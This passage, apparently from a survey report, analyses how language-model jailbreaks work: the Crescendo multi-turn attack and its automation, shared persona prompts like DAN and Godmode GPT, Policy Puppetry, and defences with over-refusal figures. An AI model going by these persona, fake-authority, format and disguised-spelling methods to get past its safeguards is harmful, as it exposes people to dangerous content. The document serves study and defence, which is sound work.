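C′, a variant of the last message, replaces "it" with the euphemism. LLaMA-2 usually begins a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of these two openings to measure refusal and compliance.

| Last message | Messages before it | Compliance with the last message |
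|---|---|---|
| B | none | 36.2% |
| B | A | 99.99% |
| C | B | 17.3% |
| C | A, B | 99.9% |
| C′ | A, B | under 1% |

The first two rows differ only in the opening. Starting with A, a question about the history of profanity that the model has no reason to refuse, raises compliance with B from 36.2% to near certainty. In the next two rows, the model has already answered B, and the opening still matters. Compliance with C is 17.3% without A and 99.9% with it. The chance that the model complies with both B and C is therefore about 6% without A (0.362 × 0.173), while with A the whole sequence almost always succeeds. The comparison can't separate the effect of the user's opening question from the effect of the model's answer to it, since removing one removes the other.

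The last two rows share the same history and differ only in how the user words the final request. When the user refers back to "it", the model writes a paragraph, but when the user names the word, even by a euphemism, the model nearly always refuses. Because the model's earlier answers are identical in both rows, the comparison isolates the effect of the last message's wording, though Russinovich and colleagues take it as evidence that using the model's own output works better than stating the task. LLaMA-2's refusal training probably makes it much more likely to refuse a request that names the forbidden thing than one that only points to it. If so, the model's refusals have the same weakness as a filter that reads one message at a time.

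The researchers also supplied the model's answer to B one sentence at a time, following each addition with C, and the probability of "Sure" rose as the answer grew. The fourth sentence had the largest influence, but the probability still reached 100% without it. Deleting other influential sentences gave similar results, so a defender can't block the attack by finding one telltale sentence. The rise faltered only where the model had included a reminder of what it was discussing, for example that the word is controversial.

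This is one sequence with a mild goal on one model, and the first word is only a proxy for the full answer. It shows that earlier turns can matter a great deal, but they may matter less for other tasks. In the automated tests, some models produced political misinformation on the first turn.

### What changes inside the model

A Microsoft team that included Russinovich and Salem returned to the question in July 2025 with *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), which examined the internal states of two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was Meta's ordinary release. Other researchers had hardened the second with "circuit breakers", fine-tuning that pushes the model's internal states on harmful material far from normal, so that the model breaks off or produces nonsense. Circuit breakers had worked very well against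 single-message attacks, and their inventors reported an average ASR of 3.8% on a range of unfamiliar ones.

Crescendo was far more successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns and ten retractions per attack. The average attack success rate was 64.2% on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the hardened one. The hardened model's rate ranged from 7% to 94% depending on the objective, and on one objective it did worse than the ordinary model.

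To find out why, the team built a probe, a small classifier that measures whether the model internally treats text as harmful. They recorded the model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at each token of the answers in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless question-and-answer pairs, then trained the probe to tell the harmful tokens from the harmless ones. It was more than 99% accurate on examples it had not seen. Next they took the final, forbidden answer from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and, keeping its wording the same, varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received with it. The team conducted these five attacks by hand because the automatic scorer's results did not always match their definition of success.

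As the team added earlier turns, the probe labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn, and with the whole conversation included, the tokens lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When the team replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose steeply. The model's internal representation of a text thus depends heavily on what precedes it. Refusal training and circuit breakers train the model to react to states that appear when someone asks for harmful content outright, and a Crescendo conversation may never produce those states. Chen and colleagues later found a similar shift toward harmless representations in many-shot attacks.

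The team then removed the labels that mark which turns were the model's and pasted the entire conversation into a single user message. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This complicates the explanation from 2024, because the change should have weakened the effect if the model gave special weight to its own words. Anthropic's experiment with fruit names is consistent with this result, since models there quickly inferred who was speaking from the pattern of the text. The effect seems to depend on the content of the context, whoever wrote it. The single-message version is not a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies, which the conversation is meant to elicit.

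Finally, the team stopped the model from attending to its own earlier replies. In some conversations, the probe then labelled more of the final answer as harmful, so those replies had helped keep the harmful label off parts of the answer. In others, little changed, and the user's messages alone seemed to be enough to have this effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not measure harmfulness itself, and that its results could reflect some other difference between the single exchanges it was trained on and the long conversations it was then applied to. They closely examined only five conversations, on two versions of one small model. The attack success rates show the failure of circuit breakers without relying on the probe.

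### Automating the conversation

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation. An attacking model, GPT-4 in their tests, receives a description of the technique, some examples and the task. It writes a question, then uses the target's reply to write the next one. Another copy of GPT-4 checks whether the question triggered a refusal or a filter. If so, the program deletes the question from the target's history, keeps a note of it for the attacking model and tries a different question, up to ten times per conversation.

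A judge, also GPT-4, rates each answer as a success or failure and gives it a score out of 100, which goes back to the attacking model as feedback. The judge sometimes marked an answer as a failure because it violated safety rules, even after concluding that it completed the task. The researchers added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning and overturn such verdicts. They also read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

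The main test ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 requests from AdvBench and compared it with four other attacks: the Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA), which prepares a series of leading questions in advance; Chain of Attack (CoA), another automated multi-turn method; many-shot jailbreaking; and PAIR. In each cell below, the first figure is the average ASR per attempt and the second is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once.

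| Target | CIA | CoA | Many-shot | PAIR | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.6% / 82% | 22% / 22% | 37% / 86% | 40% / 76% | 56.2% / 98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 42.4% / 92% | 24% / 24% | 35.4% / 88% | 33% / 80% | 82.6% / 100% |

Crescendo did best on both models, but the size of its lead depends on how it is calculated. In the abstract of the version presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Russinovich and colleagues claim "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4 and 49-71% on Gemini-Pro". These percentages are the gaps between Crescendo and its rivals divided by Crescendo's own success rate, not differences in percentage points. On GPT-4, Crescendo scored 56.2, which was 16.2 points above its closest rival, PAIR, and 34.2 above the furthest, CoA. Dividing those gaps by 56.2 gives 29% and 61%. On Gemini-Pro, Crescendo scored 82.6 and the gaps were 40.2 and 58.6 points,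 which gives 49% and 71%.

The lead was 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini-Pro. "29% higher" therefore overstates the lead in points, but it understates the lead in the ordinary sense of a percentage increase over the rival's score, because 56.2 is about 41% higher than 40.

Crescendo's lead was smaller on requests broken at least once, with 49 of the 50 broken on GPT-4 against 43 for many-shot jailbreaking. CoA's two figures are identical because the researchers ran it once per request with its default settings, while the other attacks had ten tries. One attempt at many-shot jailbreaking is a single long prompt, whereas one attempt at Crescendo can take ten rounds of conversation, with feedback from a judge after each answer. The table therefore doesn't show which attack uses the fewest messages or the least computing time.

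Russinovich and colleagues had to reconstruct the many-shot baseline, because Anthropic had published no code and had generated its invented exchanges with a private model. They tried the public model that Anthropic suggested, but it didn't work for them, so they took harmful examples from GPTFuzz, an earlier jailbreaking project. They planned to use 128 examples, but with the task these came to about 33,000 tokens, and GPT-4's standard limit was 8,000. They switched to a version with a limit of 32,000 and cut the prompt to 100 examples. Anthropic had found that the attack on Claude 2.0 kept getting stronger beyond 128 examples, so a longer or better-written prompt might have narrowed the gap with Crescendo.

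A second comparison used the same reconstruction on GPT-4, with 100 random requests from HarmBench. Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of attempts on average, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the requests, compared with 70%. The researchers then succeeded on the remaining nine by conducting the conversations by hand.

For each of 12 severe AdvBench requests, the program succeeded at least 20% of the time on all five models the researchers tried, including Claude 3 and GPT-3.5. On the researchers' own set of 15 tasks, Claude 3 and LLaMA-2 70b refused more often than the other models, but most of the successful attacks still took fewer than five turns. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 was about as vulnerable as the 70-billion one, whereas in Anthropic's many-shot tests it generally took fewer examples to jailbreak larger models. On two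 of the 15 tasks, the program never succeeded against either LLaMA-2 model.

Without retractions, GPT-4 still produced one kind of political misinformation every time, but the hardest tasks became much harder. Allowing twenty rounds instead of ten made up part of the difference. Removing the edit button from a chat service would therefore hamper the attack mainly on tasks where the model already resists it. It would not help a developer who sells access through an API, because the customer's own program sends the conversation history with each request and can leave out any part of it.

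### Reminders around every message

Anthropic had sharply weakened many-shot attacks by surrounding the prompt with warnings. Russinovich and colleagues tested two similar published defences on GPT-4, both of which add text before and after each user message. Self-Reminder instructs the model to be responsible and check its answer against its values. Goal Prioritization instructs it to put safety ahead of helpfulness and write out its thoughts before answering.

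Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization both lowered Crescendo's success rate on the more difficult tasks but made little difference on several others, including two kinds of political misinformation and a violent story. Their benefit on the difficult tasks shrank when the program had twenty turns and retractions instead of ten, and it then succeeded at a drug-related task that it had previously failed under Self-Reminder. A thirty-turn run was impossible because the thoughts that Goal Prioritization requires took up too much of GPT-4's context.

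In both cases, a reminder works by adding safety-related text near the model's next answer. This can change how the model interprets an ambiguous request, but it helps less when the request looks innocent even to a careful reader, as most requests in a Crescendo conversation do. The sentence-by-sentence experiment still offers some support for reminders, because the model's own remark that a word was controversial interrupted the rise in compliance.

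### What the developers changed

The Crescendo researchers gave five companies three months' notice and sent them a description of the technique, worked examples and the automated tool. They wrote to several people at some companies to make sure the warning arrived. They have not said which of the five worked with them on its filters.

The most detailed public account of a response is Microsoft's post *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, dated 11 April 2024. According to the post, Microsoft normally protects its products with a filter that rejects malicious prompts and a system message that tells the model how to behave, but neither helped much against Crescendo. The filter found no harmful intent in any single message, and keywords provided too little evidence. The model had no warning sign either, since each step asked for only slightly more than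 the model had just written.

Microsoft made two changes. The first was to have its input filters read the whole preceding conversation along with the newest message. Microsoft reports that passing this longer text to its existing detectors, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". This is an easy fix for any company that already runs a prompt filter, though it requires processing more text.

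The second was the "AI Watchdog", a monitoring model that Microsoft trained on adversarial examples. It checks both the user's prompts and the chat model's answers. Because it is a separate system, malicious instructions to the chat model do not influence it. Microsoft gives its commercial filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, as an example of this approach. The company also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants.

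The post gives no success rates, over-refusal figures or description of the tests, so "significantly reduced" could mean anything from a modest decline to near elimination. The benefit of using a separate model is also less clear for Crescendo than for other jailbreaks. A separate model resists a prompt that tells the chat model to drop its rules, but Crescendo contains no such instruction. It builds a context that makes the next step look normal, and the step might also look normal to a monitor that reads the same context.

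### Are output filters the only defence?

More than a year later, two of the three original researchers wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. In *Crescendo*, an article for the USENIX association's magazine, Russinovich and Salem (2025) called the problem an open question. Output filters can look for forbidden content because it still has to appear in an answer, however innocent the conversation.

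Their claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier report that an input filter had weakened the attack. They may have meant that nothing else stops the attack, which is a higher standard than weakening it. Their own data also show where output filters fall short. In the 2024 tests they ran the program's results through Microsoft's Azure content filter, which scores text from 0 to 7 for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. For one task involving misinformation about climate change, the judge gave GPT-4's best answer 100 out of 100, but the highest Azure score was 0, as the filter had no category for misinformation. Output filters depend on someone defining what to look for, and they also struggle with answers in code. For that reason Anthropic later built classifiers that judge each answer together with the conversation that produced it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional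 Classifiers++*, 2026).

Evidence on filters that read several user messages together is mostly discouraging. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested GradSafe, which detects jailbreaks by looking for a typical signature in a model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the model's weights. The score is the chance that GradSafe rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On multi-turn attacks written by people, GradSafe scored 0.81 when reading one message and 0.76 when reading three. On successful automated Crescendo attacks, it scored 0.50 with one message and well below 0.5 with three, seven or all messages.

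A score below 0.5 means that the detector rated the attacks less suspicious than real users' conversations. The study suggests that this is because real chats can contain anger, distress and sensitive subjects, while Crescendo's questions are polite and tidy. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, also did badly when it read only the user's side. This restriction may explain the contrast with Microsoft's report, which describes a filter that reads the whole pattern of the conversation. In a Crescendo conversation the forbidden subject builds up mostly in the model's replies, so a filter that combines only the user's messages misses most of it.

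*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes a defence that tracks the direction of the dialogue. It borrows from control engineering, where a controller steps in before a machine leaves its safe range. The filter, a neural barrier function (NBF), learns a boundary around safe states of a conversation and screens out messages that would carry it across. The journal version reports stronger protection than existing guardrails and a better balance with over-refusal. *MT-JailBench* (2026), however, ran a strengthened form of Crescendo against models protected by NBF and measured attack success rates of 84.1% on Llama-3-70B and 81.1% on GPT-4o. Two other defences, which rewrite the model's input or output, left the rate between 79% and 86%.

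Training the model itself has produced better results. The Crescendo paper recommended using the automated tool to generate training conversations, and in *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) did something similar with five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a short assessment before each reply. The model first lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or splitting a task into innocent parts. It then makes the best case for the user's intent being harmless and for it being harmful, and scores both. From these it derives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

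The training material also contained ordinary conversations and ones on sensitive but legitimate subjects, to discourage over-refusal. Miah and colleagues compared the resulting model with other defences on 120 harmful requests kept out of training. They also measured how often each model fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from the PHTest and XSTest sets.

| Defence | Requests Crescendo broke | PHTest answered in full | XSTest answered in full |
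|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| NBF | 60.0% | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, multi-turn version | 49.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| X-Guard (trained on multi-turn attacks) | 28.3% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Self-Reminder, multi-turn version | 25.8% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Red-Queen-Guard (trained on multi-turn attacks) | 20.8% | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 44.1% | 62.0% |

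STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, did best against Crescendo, but it beat TRACE by only about five requests out of 120. It fully answered fewer than half of the harmless PHTest questions, so much of its resistance may come from refusing anything that sounds sensitive. Self-Reminder has the same problem, which the 2024 test of that defence did not measure. TRACE kept almost all of the original model's willingness to answer.

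TRACE's assessments also changed during a conversation, as intended. Across the multi-turn attacks, it noted signs of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and it almost never did so in harmless conversations. It answered fully on 97% of first turns and declined on 76% of seventh turns. It therefore did not have to recognise the attack from the opening question, which in Crescendo is usually harmless.

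These results suggest that defences other than output filters can also help, at least for a small model. None of the three best defences against Crescendo in the table is an output filter, and the output filter built on the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 let through nearly half of the requests. However, Llama Guard is a general-purpose classifier, and a filter designed for a particular class of harmful content might do much better.

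TRACE's training data also included Crescendo attacks, so the 14.2% measures resistance to new requests that use a method seen in training. Two attacks absent from training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, down from 80.8% and 48.3% on the unprotected model. The same training reduced Crescendo's success rate on Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 89.2% to 14.2%.

The written assessments take extra time and computing power, adding about 250 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and about 520 under attack. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew the format could try to manipulate the assessment or design a conversation that avoids the 11 signs on the model's list.

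## Publicly shared universal prompts and Godmode GPT

Using a copy-and-paste prompt takes almost no work, while Crescendo requires a person or a program to read each answer before writing the next question. One person writes a block of text that gets a model to stop refusing requests and posts it online, and anyone else can paste it before their own request. People began trading such prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the people sharing them were amateurs.

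The best-known example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells ChatGPT to play an AI model with no rules. Vice called role play the key to getting around ChatGPT's filters and reported that users had gotten the character to produce slurs and conspiracy theories. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found was posted on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. By that spring, a website called Jailbreak Chat was collecting prompts and letting visitors vote on which ones worked. Fortune (2023) reported on one in which GPT-4 plays a translator and explains how to make a weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models.

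### Four common ingredients

The prompts vary widely in wording, but most combine the same few elements. The book-club assistant, whose operator forbids it to reveal how a mystery novel ends, can illustrate each one.

The most common ingredient in these prompts is an assumed persona. For example, a user could ask the assistant to play a retired critic who always gives endings away. Pretraining on fiction and dialogue teaches the model to keep a character consistent, and instruction training rewards it for doing what the user asks. Refusing would break character, so both kinds of training discourage it. Wei and colleagues called this conflict with safety training "competing objectives". Personas are also hard to screen out. When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories. A filter strict enough to catch them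 by meaning alone would also block many people who only want to play a game.

Other jailbreaks claim authority, as when a user pretends to be the operator and announces that a rule no longer applies. Some successors of DAN told ChatGPT that it was running in a special developer mode. The model receives only text and can't check who wrote it, so it has to infer authority from wording and position. Training models to rank the system message above the user's text is meant to remove this confusion.

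Many prompts also set the format of the answer. A prompt could require every reply to open with a cheerful phrase and a plot summary. Wei and colleagues had used the same method on GPT-4, because a refusal seldom follows such an opening. One group of prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection asks for two replies to each question, the second from a character who contradicts the first. The model can then refuse in the first reply, as its training favours, and still write the second.

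The last element is disguised spelling, such as "c4t" for "cat". It exploits the same gap in safety training as Base64, and if the model answers in the same spelling, a keyword filter may miss the words it is meant to catch.

These explanations fit what is known about refusal training, but Shen and colleagues did not measure the effect of each ingredient separately, because they tested whole prompts that combine several. Their data suggest that making a prompt longer doesn't help much. The average jailbreak prompt had 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt, but the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. Jailbreak prompts also don't have to be skillfully written by hand. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, and a prototype that generates them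 automatically.

### Who shared them and how long they lasted

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, six Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Platform users had marked 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts to check these labels, and they agreed almost perfectly. The total is a lower bound on what circulated, because the researchers covered only 14 sources and some people tried to hide their prompts. Members of one Discord group asked one another not to post theirs on public platforms, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

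Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The researchers measured how long prompts lasted by grouping those with similar wording and counting the days between the first and last post in each group. About 91% of the 131 groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days, spread across seven sources and involved 24 accounts. DAN and its close variants lasted 276 days, until October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works and the rest soon disappears. Part of the difference comes from the method, since a group with more posts is likely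 to have a longer gap between its first and last. The figures also measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may be longer or shorter than it kept working.

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts. Reddit and Discord had been the main sources before then. On sites such as FlowGPT, users began to package a prompt with a model and offer the two as a service, so visitors no longer had to copy the prompt themselves. Godmode GPT later offered the same kind of service on OpenAI's own site.

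### How well they worked

For the main test, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups, 55 in all. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and reviewed the questions themselves. They asked each of the 390 questions five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An answer counted as a success only if it addressed the question, so a general description of the topic did not count. The table gives the ASR per attempt.

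| Model | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because the restricted subjects included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which most of the models discussed freely. Shen and colleagues call lobbying the most vulnerable subject, but GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked directly and 89.6% with a jailbreak prompt in front, so there were few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The other subjects are more informative about the effect of jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 answered 0.7% of direct questions about fraud, 63.2% with an average jailbreak prompt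 and all of them with the best one.

Most of the prompts targeted ChatGPT, so the results for other developers' models show how well the prompts transfer. The average prompt barely raised the success rate on PaLM 2, while the best one raised it from 52.8% to 91%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

A prompt's popularity did not reliably indicate how well it worked. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the small groups on GPT-3.5. These prompts had an average success rate of 64.4%, close to that of the widely shared ones, and 16 of them exceeded 95%. A developer who tracks only widely shared prompts would miss them.

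### What OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked

OpenAI keeps dated versions of its models available, which let Shen and colleagues run the same attacks on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large groups: average | Large groups: best | Small groups: average | Small groups: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
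| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing had changed by June. In the November version of GPT-3.5, 39 of the 55 well-known prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the model answered direct questions as often as before. Using a jailbreak prompt now made it less likely to answer than using no prompt. When the researchers took prompts that had stopped working and replaced the forbidden question with a simple sum, the model refused to do the sum.

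OpenAI had not announced any such change, and Shen and colleagues inferred an undisclosed safeguard. It could have been a filter that recognised the prompts, or training on those prompts that taught the model to refuse whatever followed them. Either could explain why the model refused arithmetic, since both react to the jailbreak text rather than to harm in the question.

Small changes to the prompts should therefore get past the update, and often did. The researchers translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had another version of GPT-3.5 reword them, and introduced random typing errors. These methods raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. For the best prompt, the rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7% with errors in 1% of the words, 77.8% with 5%, and 85.7% with 10%. Beating a prompt's original rate usually took fewer than ten rewrites. The update still made the attack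 harder, since even the altered prompts averaged well below the 68.5% of March. But the 10.3% average from retesting the well-known prompts unchanged depended heavily on their exact wording.

Separate filters did little better against the full range of prompts. On the March version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies answers by type of harm, cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 percentage points but the average rate by only 9. Filters from Together and Nvidia cut the average by 3 and 2 points, respectively.

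The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had formally acknowledged the report, although the researchers also say FlowGPT's security team was investigating. OpenAI's update may have been unrelated to their warning.

### Pliny the Prompter

The pseudonymous Pliny the Prompter became the most visible author of such prompts in 2024. He had started a Discord community for jailbreakers in May 2023, and he published his prompts on X and in a public GitHub collection. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m. The prompt was only a few lines long, much shorter than the typical DAN variant, and relied on a dictated answer format and disguised spelling. VentureBeat reported that with this prompt GPT-4o would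 write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose X-ray images.

In an interview with the outlet, Pliny said he hoped to convince people that guardrails are mostly futile and that developers would do better to remove them. He also saw public jailbreaking as a service to the companies because it finds weaknesses before they cause harm. He said the companies that had contacted him were "quite impressed" and that none had banned him, though he had received warnings.

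VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Pliny said that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks, and that when someone told him one had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would revive it. He offered no test records, and a jailbreaker has an interest in making this claim, but Shen and colleagues' experiment with typing errors makes it plausible. Both accounts could be true, since a patch can block the posted text but not a slightly different version.

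He said he had the most trouble with systems that accept only limited kinds of input, such as voice, and those with strict content filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. He listed Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and GPT-4o among the easiest. This is one person's impression, but it is useful to defenders because it suggests that restrictions outside the model hindered him more than the model's own refusals.

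### Godmode GPT

On 29 May 2024 Pliny released Godmode GPT, a custom GPT with a jailbreak prompt built into its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison's first impression of custom GPTs was that they were "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning the standard model wrapped in preset instructions, though he came to think that the combination of features offered more than that (Willison 2023, *Exploring GPTs*). OpenAI let any paying user make a custom GPT and add it to its store, so Pliny could build Godmode GPT without special access to the model, and visitors could use it without writing a jailbreak prompt.

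Pliny announced that Godmode GPT got past most guardrails and posted screenshots of it explaining how to make an illegal drug and an incendiary weapon. Reporters at the news site Futurism tried it while it was still online. According to BGR, it helped them with a request about making a different drug and told them how to start a car without a key. Its answers used disguised spelling. Tom's Hardware suspected that this was how the jailbreak worked, but said Pliny might simply like the style. OpenAI did not answer Futurism's question about Godmode GPT.

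The evidence for what Godmode GPT could do consists of its maker's screenshots and a few requests by journalists. Nobody published a success rate or checked whether the instructions it gave were correct. BGR's writer noted that a patient person could probably find such information online. The episode shows little more than that the packaged prompt worked on GPT-4o for at least some serious requests.

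OpenAI removed Godmode GPT within hours, after posts about it spread on X and Futurism reported on it. The publicity probably explains some of the speed. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* summarises a survey by the news site TechCrunch, which found many custom GPTs in the store that appeared to violate OpenAI's policies. A jailbroken GPT that attracted less attention might have stayed up longer.

Removing Godmode GPT ended the easiest way to use the jailbreak, which mattered most for people who would not have looked for a prompt themselves. The removal did not change GPT-4o, so anyone who had saved the instructions could build another custom GPT. BGR's writer was certain that OpenAI had also taken steps against similar instructions, but OpenAI mentioned none in its statement to Futurism. It did not announce any new filter or further training, so outsiders can't separate the effect of removing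 the product from that of any fix to the model.

### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025 HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, announced a universal prompt that it said worked on nearly all leading models. The technique, Policy Puppetry, recombines older methods. It claims authority through the prompt's layout, uses role play, and in an advanced version adds disguised spelling. Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, explains that the attacker formats the prompt to resemble a policy file, a document of settings and rules, so that the model treats it as a legitimate instruction. In HiddenLayer's examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote scenes for a television medical drama that contained instructions for producing dangerous materials.

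In HiddenLayer's statement *Universal Bypass Discovery*, Sestito (2025) calls this the first single prompt of its kind since developers began training models to rank some instructions above others. The qualification matters because the best prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests had already succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models from five developers. Sestito lists models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others, and claims that an attacker can use the technique on any model without knowing which one it is.

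HiddenLayer's tests are good evidence that the weakness was widespread in the spring of 2025, but they reveal little about how reliably anyone could exploit it. In its technical post of 24 April 2025, the company marks the attack as effective on each of 21 models but does not report how many attempts it made, the success rate or who judged the answers. A mark could therefore mean that the attack worked every time or only once in fifty attempts. Three of the models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed "minor adjustments", so the same text did not work on every model. HiddenLayer also did not show that the answers were accurate and detailed enough to meet the stricter definition of a universal jailbreak that Sharma and colleagues use.

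Neither Sestito nor Tangermann reports a reply from any of the developers. Sestito argues that the weakness would be extremely difficult to fix because it comes from the training data. More safety training might suppress this trick, but others would take its place and the model might get worse at legitimate tasks. Removing other kinds of unwanted content from training data has proved infeasible. Sestito concludes that customers need external monitoring, which HiddenLayer sells.

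The prediction that new tricks will replace old ones fits what happened in November 2023, when reworded prompts got around OpenAI's safeguard on GPT-3.5. The case for HiddenLayer's monitor is weaker, since Sestito gives no figures for how often it would catch the attack or how many harmless prompts it would flag.

### The "Dark LLMs" paper

A month later, *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, made the more troubling claim that many of the leading models it tested were still vulnerable to a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. The researchers then built a more comprehensive universal attack on the same idea, which got past the safety measures of nearly all the models. The paper's title refers to models that were deliberately built without safeguards or had them removed by jailbreaking.

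If this is right, developers had more than half a year to block a published method and did not. But the paper is only a few pages long and leaves out the details needed to check the claim. Fire and colleagues do not say which versions they tested, how many requests or attempts they made, how often they succeeded or how they judged the answers. They also withhold the prompt, which is a reasonable precaution, but they could have published the other details without helping an attacker.

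Ben-Gurion University's press statement, *Proceed with Caution*, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It quotes Michael Fire as saying that "every model we tested" gave illicit and unethical answers, whereas the paper reports such answers from "nearly all" models under the stronger attack and "many" under the original one. Only the result for the original attack bears on whether developers had fixed the published method. Even that result could count a model as vulnerable if it generally resisted the method but failed once in many tries.

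The accounts of how the companies replied also differ. Fire and colleagues contacted several leading developers through direct messages and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. They write that several companies never answered, and that others said such jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. Ben-Gurion University mentions only one major company that failed to respond and says that others dismissed the problem as non-critical. The researchers name none of the companies, so no company can be held accountable for its response. In both accounts the companies gave the report low priority, and the university adds that most of them regard jailbreaks as minor compared with privacy breaches and software bugs.

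The researchers who discovered Crescendo got a better reception, but they were at Microsoft and supplied worked examples and a testing tool. Fire and colleagues may have had less to offer or fewer contacts, and their paper doesn't describe what they sent.

Fire and colleagues agree with Sestito that the weakness starts with the training data but draw the opposite conclusion. They rank selecting that data carefully first among their remedies, ahead of filters, methods for making a trained model forget, and continuous testing. Selecting data could limit what a model knows about weapons, but it would not resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing them, so a persona could still draw out whatever dangerous knowledge remained. Wei and colleagues identified this conflict, and the university's statement also gives it as the reason these prompts work.

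The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT grew from about 13,500 members in 2023, by Shen and colleagues' count, to about 141,000 in 2025, according to Fire and colleagues. Fire and colleagues also warn that developers cannot update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so later fixes will not reach those copies.

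## Skeleton Key

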